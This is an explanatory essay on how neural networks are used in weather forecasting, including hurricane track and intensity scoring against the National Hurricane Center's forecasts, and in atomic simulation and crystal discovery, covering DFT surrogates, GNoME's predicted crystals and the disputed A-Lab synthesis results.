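Every forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A forecasting program divides the air into a three-dimensional grid and needs a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each cell. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure only some of these, at scattered places and times. The program fills the gaps with its most recent forecast for the current hour. It then corrects that forecast towards the measurements, giving more weight to whichever source is usually more accurate. If the earlier forecast put a place at 14 °C, a thermometer there reads 16 °C and the two are equally reliable, the estimate is 15 °C. Meteorologists call the finished global estimate an analysis.

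The program then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the program represents them with approximate rules. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is one of the leading programs. It belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many countries fund jointly. In 2020 the IFS had cells about 10 km across in 137 layers, according to *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020). Calculations on this scale need a supercomputer.

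Small errors in the analysis grow with every step, and after a week or two they dominate the forecast. Agencies therefore run the program many times from slightly different starting states. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If a storm hits Florida in 15 of 50 members, forecasters can put the chance at about 30%.

### How a learned forecaster works

A learned forecaster also starts from an analysis, but it uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction, or "reanalysis", of the world's weather since 1940. To make ERA5, ECMWF ran one version of its physics-based program over the whole period, using old measurements to correct it as in a daily forecast. The result covers the whole atmosphere for every hour, including places where nobody was taking measurements.

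The 40 years from 1979 to 2018 contain about 350,000 hourly snapshots. That is under a third of the number of pictures in the ImageNet contest's training set, but each snapshot on a grid of 0.25 degrees (about 28 km) has a million points, with many values at each. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, but not the laws of motion, and predicts the state typically six hours later. The computer compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the network's weights, much as in AlexNet's training. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps.

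### WeatherBench

Stephan Rasp and colleagues set up a shared test for such programs, WeatherBench, in 2020. It offered ERA5 data in a convenient form, scoring rules, and baseline forecasts from the IFS and two coarser versions of it. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), by researchers at Google and ECMWF, covers forecasts for 1 to 14 days ahead and adds a public website with current scores. Its measures follow established practice at the leading forecasting centres.

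The basic measure is the root mean square error (RMSE). *HEAL-ViT* (2024), which describes another learned forecaster, gives the WeatherBench 2 formula, which amounts to:

RMSE = √(average of w × (forecast − outcome)²)

The average runs over all forecasts and grid cells. The weight w reflects a cell's area, because cells on a latitude-longitude grid get smaller towards the poles. Squaring makes large errors count for more. For example, temperature errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees have a mean of 2 degrees but an RMSE of about 2.4.

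WeatherBench meets the criterion of shared data and a shared task, but its outcomes are public. It is therefore not a blind test like CASP or the ImageNet contest, and it relies on researchers to keep the test years out of training. This matters less than in other fields because each new day's weather is a blind test of any program in regular use.

### From single forecasts to ensembles

Early machine-learning models borrowed from computer vision. One 2020 model, pretrained on climate simulations, was a ResNet, the design that won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Their grids were still too coarse to show a hurricane properly. *FourCastNet* (2022), from a team led by Nvidia, used a finer grid and reproduced the fall in pressure as Hurricane Michael grew from a tropical depression into a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, within about 72 hours in 2018. The team still wanted more rigorous studies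 before anyone treated deep learning as a mature way to forecast hurricanes.

Two better-known systems appeared in scientific journals in 2023. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A five-day forecast can take five 24-hour steps instead of 20 six-hour ones, so less error builds up. Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses a mesh of points around the globe, each linked to both near and distant points, and updates each point's state from the points linked to it. According to *GraphCast* (2022), the system produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It beat the best single-run physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at one height three days ahead.

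This generation of networks shared a fault that came from training them to minimise squared error. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) points out that such a network does best by predicting the average of all possible outcomes. If a storm has an even chance of striking a town, with winds of 40 metres per second if it does and 10 if it does not, a forecast of 25 has the lowest expected squared error, even though the wind will not be 25 in either case. On a weather map, this averaging looks like blur. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe the output of the early systems as overly smooth, without the small features of real weather.

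GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, produces an ensemble instead. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the latest weather, until a plausible next state remains. Different noise produces a different member of the ensemble, so each member can be sharp. A later design, the Functional Generative Network (FGN), needs only one pass and varies its forecasts through small random changes inside the network. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 uses this design.

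Ensembles need a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) defines as a generalisation of the average error. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error. For an ensemble, it is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members. The second term rewards spread, so bunching all the members around the average does not improve a network's score.

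ECMWF put its own machine learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. A 51-member ensemble version followed on 1 July, and ECMWF upgraded both in May 2026.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of the temperature near the ground over all land areas in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the IFS ensemble's. But agencies usually correct raw output statistically before publishing it, and one common correction alone lowered the IFS ensemble's CRPS by 14%. These figures put WeatherNext 2's advantage over the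 corrected forecasts at about 13%. This is a smaller win than AlexNet's, but it held at every lead time tested, up to five days, so weather forecasting passes the test of a clear win.

### The hurricane record

Hurricanes were among the hardest cases. Large air currents steer a storm, so coarse global programs can predict its track. Its intensity, the strength of its winds, depends on processes near its centre that seemed to require a fine-grained local program. Storms in ERA5 are too weak, and a network trained only on ERA5 tends to make them too weak as well. In 2025, ECMWF's learned forecaster predicted hurricane tracks better than the conventional IFS, but its intensity forecasts showed no skill. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, describes the failure in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

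Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and an archive of nearly 5,000 past storms with their recorded winds. In effect, a storm's maximum wind became an extra grid point for the network to predict. *Nature* published the results in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. The company estimates that this equals about a decade of progress at the usual rate. The model uses a 28 km grid, but a version with 111 km cells also did well. Meteorologists had thought fine detail was essential for predicting intensity, and DeepMind's researchers do not fully understand why a coarse grid is enough.

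The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using machine-learning models in its operations in late June 2025, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told the news agency AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). After each season, the NHC scores its own forecasts and those of the models against a final record of each storm's track and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms. In 2025, the official two-day track forecasts for the Atlantic were off by 53.4 nautical miles (99 km) on average. Their skill was 72%, which implies that the baseline was off by about 190 nautical miles.

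In 2025, DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead, and it beat the official eastern Pacific track forecasts from two to five days ahead. For intensity in the Atlantic, the official forecasts were better at 12 and 96 hours and about as good as the model at other ranges. In the eastern Pacific, specialised hurricane programs did better than the model on intensity beyond two days. Lowry's account of the season is more favourable to the model, putting it ahead of the official forecast at nearly every range. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the model was not yet available.

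The best-known success of that year was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October. Four days before landfall the NHC predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles. In NOAA's review of the season, DeepMind's model performed best on the storm's track, predicting it about as accurately as the official forecast or slightly more so. The main American physics-based model predicted that the storm would turn away too early.

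In 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's model to some of the consensus aids, or blends of forecasts, that its staff rely on, and the model's lead in predicting storm tracks grew. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and its five-day error was up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. On intensity it only matched the official forecast, and a consensus aid beat both. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.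 The NHC's blended forecast was again better on the storm's strength.

Franklin and Cangialosi both co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper, so they are not outsiders. But the NHC's scoring method is much older than the model, and the model beat the NHC's own forecast. The five-day result is more striking because the forecasters could consult the model while they worked and would, on average, have predicted the track more accurately by copying it.

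A model's predicted storm track can shift sharply from one run to the next, and officials deciding on an evacuation need a forecast that does not swing widely every six hours. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) therefore accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predicted track shifted erratically at first. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

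### Dependence on physics

Most learned forecasters still need physics-based programs to produce their starting states. ECMWF acknowledges that AIFS depends on traditional forecasting, because ERA5 and the daily analyses supply its training data and starting states. Wessel and colleagues note that a few new systems forecast directly from measurements, which could eventually remove the need for a physics-based analysis.

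Despite this dependence, learned forecasters do more than copy the IFS. A surrogate model, which imitates a slower physical simulation, is normally no more accurate than the original. These networks are more accurate than the IFS, probably because ERA5 contains measurements as well as physics. The measurements repeatedly correct the reconstruction towards what really happened, so the networks learn partly from real weather.

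Some faults do carry over to the learned models. Physics-based programs have trouble with still, cold air near the ground at night, and Wessel and colleagues found a milder version of the same day-and-night error pattern in the learned ensembles. Weak storm winds are a more serious example. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. In about 90% of comparisons across 41 storms from 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did. It also located the strongest winds more accurately but underestimated their speed. Its winds stayed close to those in ERA5, even though DeepMind had trained it further on ECMWF's more recent analyses, in which storms are stronger.

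Ensembles have therefore removed much of the blurring, but they still make storms somewhat too weak. The test by Chalumeau and colleagues used winds from the global grid, whereas the model that the NHC uses was also trained on the storm archive, which probably explains its better record on intensity. ECMWF has taken a simpler approach. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that adjusts the storm's strength after the main forecast. It cut the intensity error on storms from 2025 to about a third, according to Lowry, but so far it works only with the single forecast and not with the ensemble.

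### Weather without precedent

Methods that interpolate may fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Meteorologists call plausible but unobserved extreme events "gray swans". Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested for this failure in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025) by training FourCastNet without any Category 3 to 5 storms and then having it forecast Category 5 storms. Its everyday forecasts were about as good as with the full training data, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

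In a worldwide comparison, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that learned models underestimated the frequency and intensity of real record-breaking heat and wind. Physics-based models did better.

Wessel and colleagues object that such comparisons mostly use single forecasts. A network that minimises squared error predicts an average, which will nearly always fall short of a record. A single physics-based run simulates one possible future, which may overshoot. Looking only at days when a record occurred favours the physics-based run, even if it also predicts many records that never happen. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles on record-breaking heat in 2022, meaning temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the IFS ensemble at estimating the chance of a record.

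| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per record forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

A figure of 1 in the last column would mean that records occurred as often as the ensemble implied. The raw IFS predicted too few records. For London's extreme heat on 19 July 2022, every member of the IFS forecast from three and a half days earlier was too cool. Statistical correction reduced the number of records the IFS missed, but made it predict too many.

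This is a good answer to Zhang and colleagues, at least for heat, though it covers only one year. It is a weaker answer to the experiment with the missing storms. A record temperature for London in July may be ordinary in Spain, so the network's training data probably included similar heat somewhere. FourCastNet also had some success with storms that were missing from its training data in only one basin. It remains doubtful whether a learned forecaster can predict an event more extreme than any in its training data, anywhere in the world. The equations in a physics-based program apply to a storm of any strength, although its approximate rules for clouds are also partly based on past weather.

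### Why agencies run both

Agencies need an analysis to start from, and they also gain accuracy by using both learned and physics-based models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the two make different kinds of errors, so a forecaster can learn from their disagreement. He also says the official forecast is more accurate than any single model over many storms, but the NHC's own track figures for 2025 do not support this. Resolution also matters, since ECMWF (2025) runs its learned ensemble on a coarser grid than its physics-based one.

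Forecasters are also uneasy about relying on a program they cannot explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists like to know why they are getting the right answer, but that McNoldy does not know why with these models. Brown adds that human specialists, unlike the algorithm, examine live aircraft and satellite data on a storm's structure.

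Weather forecasting therefore only partly meets the test of adoption. ECMWF had a learned forecaster in operation three years after FourCastNet, which is quick for an agency whose mistakes can lead to deaths. But forecasters still use their older tools alongside the new one, whereas vision researchers dropped hand-designed measurements. Forecasting more clearly meets the test of use, because official hurricane forecasts now draw on learned models, and people rely partly on those forecasts when deciding whether to leave their homes.

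The evidence on whether weather models transfer to new tasks is mixed. DeepMind's researchers use the same model for everyday weather and for hurricanes, and others are working on ways to adapt large weather models to new tasks with little computation. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) worked backwards through a weather model to find small changes to the starting state that would have made Hurricane Fiona (2022) hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Engineers and insurers could use such invented storms to prepare for real ones, if the model is realistic so far from ordinary weather. These tasks all concern the atmosphere, so they cover a narrower range than researchers found for ImageNet networks.

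## Simulating atoms and finding new materials

Chemists, like weather forecasters, have equations that work, but solving them takes so much computation that they can rarely simulate more than a few hundred atoms at once. Neural networks can now approximate these calculations thousands of times faster. Researchers have also used such networks to propose hundreds of thousands of crystals that nobody had made. The approximations have been much more successful than the search for new materials, mainly because researchers can check a predicted energy on a computer but have to run laboratory experiments to find out whether a proposed crystal forms.

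### Density functional theory

Chemists can work out much of what they want to know about a group of atoms from its energy. Left alone, atoms settle into an arrangement where the energy is low, and the force on each atom depends on how quickly the energy changes as the atom moves. This energy is hard to calculate, mostly because each electron affects all the others. Quantum mechanics gives the electrons' energy exactly in principle, but exact solutions are feasible only for very small systems.

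Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of electrons from their density, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space, instead of tracking every electron's relation to every other. The energy is the sum of the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei, their repulsion from one another, and a correction for what this picture leaves out. Theorists proved in 1964 that an exact formula for the energy in terms of the density exists, but nobody knows the correction term exactly. Chemists choose among approximations to it, called functionals, and the more accurate ones usually take more computation. A DFT program starts from a guessed density, works out how electrons would behave in it, and repeats the calculation with the resulting density until the density stops changing.

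The computing time for a density functional theory calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, as Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. A structure ten times larger therefore takes about a thousand times as long. Simulating motion takes longer still, because the computer has to calculate the forces, move every atom a tiny distance and repeat, sometimes a million times. Chemists have long had a faster alternative in classical force fields, which treat chemical bonds roughly as springs, but most of these cannot describe bonds breaking and forming.

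### Training a network to imitate DFT

A learned interatomic potential is a model, nowadays usually a neural network, that learns from DFT results to predict the energy and forces for new arrangements of atoms. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, describe a family of such networks from Meta. The network gives each atom a list of numbers that at first depends only on its element. In each layer it updates every list using the lists of all atoms within 6 Å, so the list gradually comes to describe the atom's surroundings. At the end it converts the lists into a single energy. The computer then finds the forces by calculus:

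force on an atom = −(change in energy ÷ change in the atom's position)

Training compares the network's predicted energy and forces with the DFT values and adjusts the weights, much as in AlexNet's training. Some networks predict the forces separately instead of deriving them from the energy. This is faster, but a simulated molecule can then gain or lose energy without a physical cause. Wood and colleagues first train UMA to predict forces separately, then switch to derived forces for the final stage.

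Each atom has a limited number of neighbours within 6 Å, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about ten times as long, compared with a thousand times as long for DFT. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the fastest version of UMA can evaluate a structure of 1,000 atoms 24 times a second. At that speed, a million steps take about half a day, but at a typical step length they cover only about a nanosecond of the atoms' motion. Berkeley Lab's *Computational Chemistry Unlocked* (2025) puts the general speed-up over DFT at 10,000 times.

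Learned potentials are surrogate models in a stricter sense than learned weather models, because they are trained only on DFT results, while the weather models also learned from measurements. Learned potentials therefore pick up DFT's errors as well. They can still improve on the DFT that a chemist would otherwise have run, if their training data came from a more accurate functional than the chemist had the computing power to use.

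### From Open Catalyst to Open Molecules

The datasets that launched the field held fewer than a million calculations each and covered a handful of elements, such as carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. In 2020 Meta began releasing much larger datasets made with universities and national laboratories. The figures below for the earlier datasets come from a talk by Samuel Blau, a chemist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who co-led the newest project. Blau's slides have the same title as the paper by Levine and colleagues. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour.

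| Dataset | Subject | DFT calculations | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Catalyst 2020 and 2022 | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 230 million | about 400 million |
| OpenDAC 2023 | Porous materials that absorb gases | 29 million | about 400 million |
| Open Materials 2024 | Inorganic crystals | 100 million | about 400 million |
| Open Molecules 2025 | Molecules | over 140 million | 6.6 billion |

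The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) dataset had just over 100 million calculations when it came out in May 2025 and has grown since. A single processor core would have needed about 750,000 years to produce it. Meta ran nearly all the calculations on servers that would otherwise have been idle. The dataset covers the 83 elements from hydrogen to bismuth, in structures of up to 350 atoms. Structures in earlier molecular datasets averaged 20 to 30 atoms, according to Berkeley Lab.

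The team wanted examples of difficult chemistry as well as stable molecules. It cut small regions out of measured protein structures, built metal complexes by attaching random molecules to metal atoms, and took snapshots of simulated battery fluids. For reactions, it used an artificial force to push together atoms that should bond and pull apart those that should separate, then sampled the arrangements of the atoms along the way. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos contributes to unprecedented dataset to train AI models* (2025) reports about 20,000 structures for each of the 17 rare earth elements, compared with about 1,000 in the next-largest dataset.

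UMA trained on OMol25 and four other datasets together, about half a billion structures in all. These come from different functionals and different programs, so the same atoms can have different energies in two of them. The network therefore receives a label for the kind of DFT it should imitate. The medium-sized version holds several sets of weights, W₁, W₂ and so on, and blends them for each job:

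W* = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + …

The proportions α depend on the elements present, the total charge and the DFT label, none of which changes during a simulation. The computer can therefore blend the weights once and reuse the result at every step. This version has 1.4 billion weights but uses only about 50 million for any one structure, which gives it some of the benefit of a large network at the speed of a small one.

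### How accurate the networks are

Chemists usually count an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) as "chemical accuracy". Reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier, so at room temperature a 1 kcal/mol error in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold. Levine and colleagues tested several networks trained on the full OMol25 data. The networks' average differences from DFT, in kcal/mol, were as follows:

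| Task | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Strain in a drug molecule when it binds | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Energy differences between shapes of one molecule | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Adding or removing a proton | about 0.5 | about 1.2 |
| Attraction between a drug molecule and a protein | 0.45 | 6.86 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 3.15 | 7.81 |
| Changing how the electrons' spins line up | 5.69 | 10.12 |
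| Pulling molecules more than 6 Å apart | 0.74 | 9.70 |

For the first three tasks, the networks are nearly as good as the DFT they imitate. They also generalise fairly well. The team kept metal-containing proteins out of the training data, and the medium-sized UMA had about the same error on them (1.27 kcal/mol) as on ordinary molecules with unfamiliar formulas (1.38).

Results are much worse where charge or spin changes. Larger networks cut the error on electrons by nearly half but the error on spins by only about a quarter, and Levine and colleagues conclude that size alone will not make these predictions good enough. Some networks also predict sudden jumps in energy as molecules move beyond the 6 Å limit. The dataset has no polymers, no radioactive elements heavier than bismuth, and few structures with several metal atoms. Levine and colleagues also consider its coverage of lanthanides,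 which make up most of the rare earths, limited despite the 20,000 structures per element.

Wood and colleagues compared UMA with rough thresholds for practical usefulness outside molecular chemistry. For the energy with which molecules stick to catalysts, the threshold is 100 millielectronvolts (meV); 43 meV per molecule equals 1 kcal/mol. The medium-sized UMA had an error of 32 meV, compared with 149 meV for an earlier network trained only on catalysts. With unfamiliar molecules on unfamiliar catalysts, UMA's error rose to 46 meV and the earlier network's rose to 307 meV. UMA's error is within the useful range for crystals but about three times the threshold for gas-absorbing materials.

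Agreement with DFT does not guarantee a usable simulation. *UniFFBench* (2025) tested general-purpose potentials against laboratory measurements and recorded how many simulations finished. Their time per step varied only about fourfold, but their useful speed varied more than 53-fold when they were penalized for failed runs, which implies that at least one potential completed fewer than a tenth of its simulations.

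### "An AlphaFold moment"

Blau's slides quote a user of Rowan, a computational chemistry platform, who called the release "an AlphaFold moment for computational chemistry". Another user reported getting much better energies than from the DFT they had the resources to run, and running calculations on systems that were previously too large to attempt. Both comments come from satisfied users and appear in the developers' own presentation, but the second describes a real change in what a chemist with ordinary resources can do.

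The comparison with AlphaFold is weaker on testing, because CASP compares predictions with measured structures, whereas the OMol25 leaderboard compares them with more DFT calculations. Atomic simulation has shared data and a shared task, but a perfect score would only show that a model reproduces DFT perfectly. The models' clear advantage is mostly speed. For accuracy, the natural baselines are the fast approximate methods that chemists use when DFT is too slow. In one such comparison in the slides, on a standard set of reactions and molecules, an early UMA had a weighted error of 6.1 kcal/mol, compared with 9.3 for the approximate method g-xTB. That is a solid improvement, about the same in relative terms as AlexNet's.

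The field's best result is that one network handles catalysts, crystals and drug-like molecules without further training. This transfer is closer to what Ruder meant by an ImageNet moment than anything in weather forecasting. Adoption is under way but hard to measure. Blau advises that simulations of well-behaved crystals should now always start from a pretrained potential. The first outside paper to use OMol25 or UMA appeared 25 days after the release, and researchers were soon using the networks to search for transition states, the brief arrangements that atoms pass through during a reaction. Most users would otherwise have run DFT, and they still run it when charge or spin matters.

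### What makes a crystal "stable"

Faster energy calculations also speed up the search for new crystals, since a crystal can last only if its atoms have no easy way to reach a lower energy. Its energy has to be compared with that of the other substances the same atoms could form. Suppose that the pure elements A and B have zero energy and a known compound AB has −500 meV per atom. A proposed crystal A₃B is then compared with a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half the atoms in this mixture belong to AB, so the threshold for stability is −250 meV per atom. At −240 meV, A₃B would be 10 meV above the threshold and would tend to break up. At −270 meV, it would be stable and would lower the threshold for later candidates.

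Materials scientists call the set of these thresholds the convex hull. They usually compute it for absolute zero, and crystals with energies slightly above the hull can still survive for a long time, as diamond does. The hull is a useful first filter because computing it requires only energies.

### GNoME

Google DeepMind applied this filter on a very large scale in its Graph Networks for Materials Exploration (GNoME) project, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). The team began with about 69,000 entries from the Materials Project, one of the public databases whose arrival some people had called materials science's ImageNet moment. They trained a network to predict a crystal's energy, then generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals with another element.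 They used the network to select promising candidates, calculated their energies with DFT, and added the results to the training data for the next round. In a second search, they started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

After six rounds, the network's average error had fallen from 21 to 11 meV per atom. At the start, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the crystals the network predicted to be stable. By the end, it confirmed more than 80%. In the search from formulas, it confirmed 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier work. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to those in earlier databases, and 381,000 of them remained stable when they were also compared with one another. The previous total of computed stable crystals was about 48,000.

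Merchant and colleagues compared GNoME's list of predicted crystals with crystals that other researchers had made in the meantime, and found 736 matches. This is good evidence that GNoME can find crystals that exist. Nobody had tried to make most of the others on the list, so the share that matched, 0.2%, is not a success rate. The team also recalculated some of its crystals with a more accurate functional, and 84% of those with two or three elements stayed stable.

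### Small errors near the threshold

Other groups can compare their networks on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark and public leaderboard created by Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025). It tests how well networks choose which crystals deserve a DFT calculation. Each network receives crystals whose atoms are not yet in their final positions, because finding those positions with DFT would use up the time the network is supposed to save. A crystal counts as a discovery if the network correctly places it below the threshold. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that this threshold always comes from DFT.

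The benchmark's first paper, *Matbench Discovery* (2023), warns that a network with accurate energies can still produce many false discoveries if its predictions lie close to the stability threshold. Suppose a network screens 1,000 candidates, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 meV per atom, which makes the average absolute error about 16 meV per atom. According to DFT, 100 of the candidates are stable by 10 meV per atom, 300 miss the threshold by 10 meV, and 600 miss it by 100 meV.

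An error of more than 10 meV in the wrong direction misclassifies a crystal near the threshold, and this happens about 31% of the time. The network therefore identifies 69 of the 100 stable crystals, but it also classifies 93 of the 300 near misses as stable. It almost never makes this mistake with the 600 others. Of the 162 crystals it classifies as stable, 93 (57%) are not. If the 300 had missed the threshold by 50 meV instead, the same network, with the same average error, would have misclassified about two of them, and only 3% of the crystals it classified as stable would have been unstable.

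Networks now do well on the Matbench Discovery benchmark. In February 2026, EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced that a university laboratory had taken first place from Meta, though newer entries have since overtaken it. The leading network, dated 31 October 2026, has an average error of 17 meV per atom, and about 93% of the crystals it calls stable are stable according to DFT. The network's error is about the same as in the worked example, so the benchmark probably contains fewer near misses than the example does. A chemist exploring variations on one known compound may find many more near misses than the benchmark contains.

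### Order that may not exist

Researchers used DFT to check the crystals on GNoME's list, so critics have concentrated less on the network's own errors than on compositional disorder, which the DFT calculation leaves out. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt, but the calculation puts one definite element at each position.

An orderly arrangement of atoms usually has the lowest energy at absolute zero, but high temperatures favor disorder because there are so many more ways to be disordered. When two elements share positions evenly and at random, disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is about 76 meV, several times the errors that Matbench Discovery measures. A calculation at absolute zero can therefore predict a new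 ordered crystal where a chemist would obtain a disordered one, which may have been known for decades.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found many GNoME crystals whose atomic arrangements seem unlikely. One puts terbium and samarium, two nearly interchangeable rare earths, in separate positions, which they consider highly improbable. They also picked ten entries at random from the full list and found a known crystal with a matching structure for each, usually one with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, but if only three-quarters of the list had such matches, all ten would match about 6% of the time. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as plutonium and actinium. Actinium is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of it.

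The two chemists found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They also argued that a compound becomes a material only when it has shown some use. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

Some of this criticism is about how new the compounds are. A new composition in a familiar structure is still a new compound, and Cheetham and Seshadri call one of GNoME's predictions of this kind impressive. They also consider the overall compositions credible. But a predicted crystal is much less novel if two of its elements would be mixed in the real material, and later work suggests this could be common. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used another learned model to select 45,195 GNoME structures that looked possible to make. About 86% of them contained two metals close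 enough in size to swap places.

Nobody has yet shown how many of GNoME's crystals are ordered versions of known disordered crystals. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) compared a sample of them with experimental records and found a known disordered parent for 0.73%. The paper treats this figure as a minimum because the records of disordered crystals are incomplete.

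### The A-Lab

On the day *Nature* published GNoME's paper, it also published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attempt to make predicted materials with robots. The work was done at the A-Lab in Berkeley, a self-driving laboratory where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Models trained on published recipes suggest ingredients and a temperature. Robotic arms mix the powders, heat them and grind the product. An X-ray instrument then records a diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged, and software works out which substances could have produced it. If less than half of the product is the target material, another program proposes a different route based on the reactions seen so far.

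The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Only about 30% of the 353 recipes the robots tried produced their target. The second program improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had not formed at all with the first recipes. The robots' success with a target was not clearly related to how far it lay above or below the stability threshold. Most failures involved reactions that were too slow, which an energy calculation does not show.

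In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They looked at 43 products, including partial successes and those that had needed human help. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products that the original team had classed as full successes. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the measured pattern very badly. In 24, they found no sign of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. Three compounds were correctly identified but had already been reported.

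Mg₃NiO₄ shows how such a mistake can happen. The predicted structure had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The spacing between the atoms is almost exactly that expected for a random three-to-one mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

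The A-Lab team replied in stages, and *Nature* published the team's formal reply in January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They also dropped another compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, counting a target as made whether its atoms are ordered or partly disordered.

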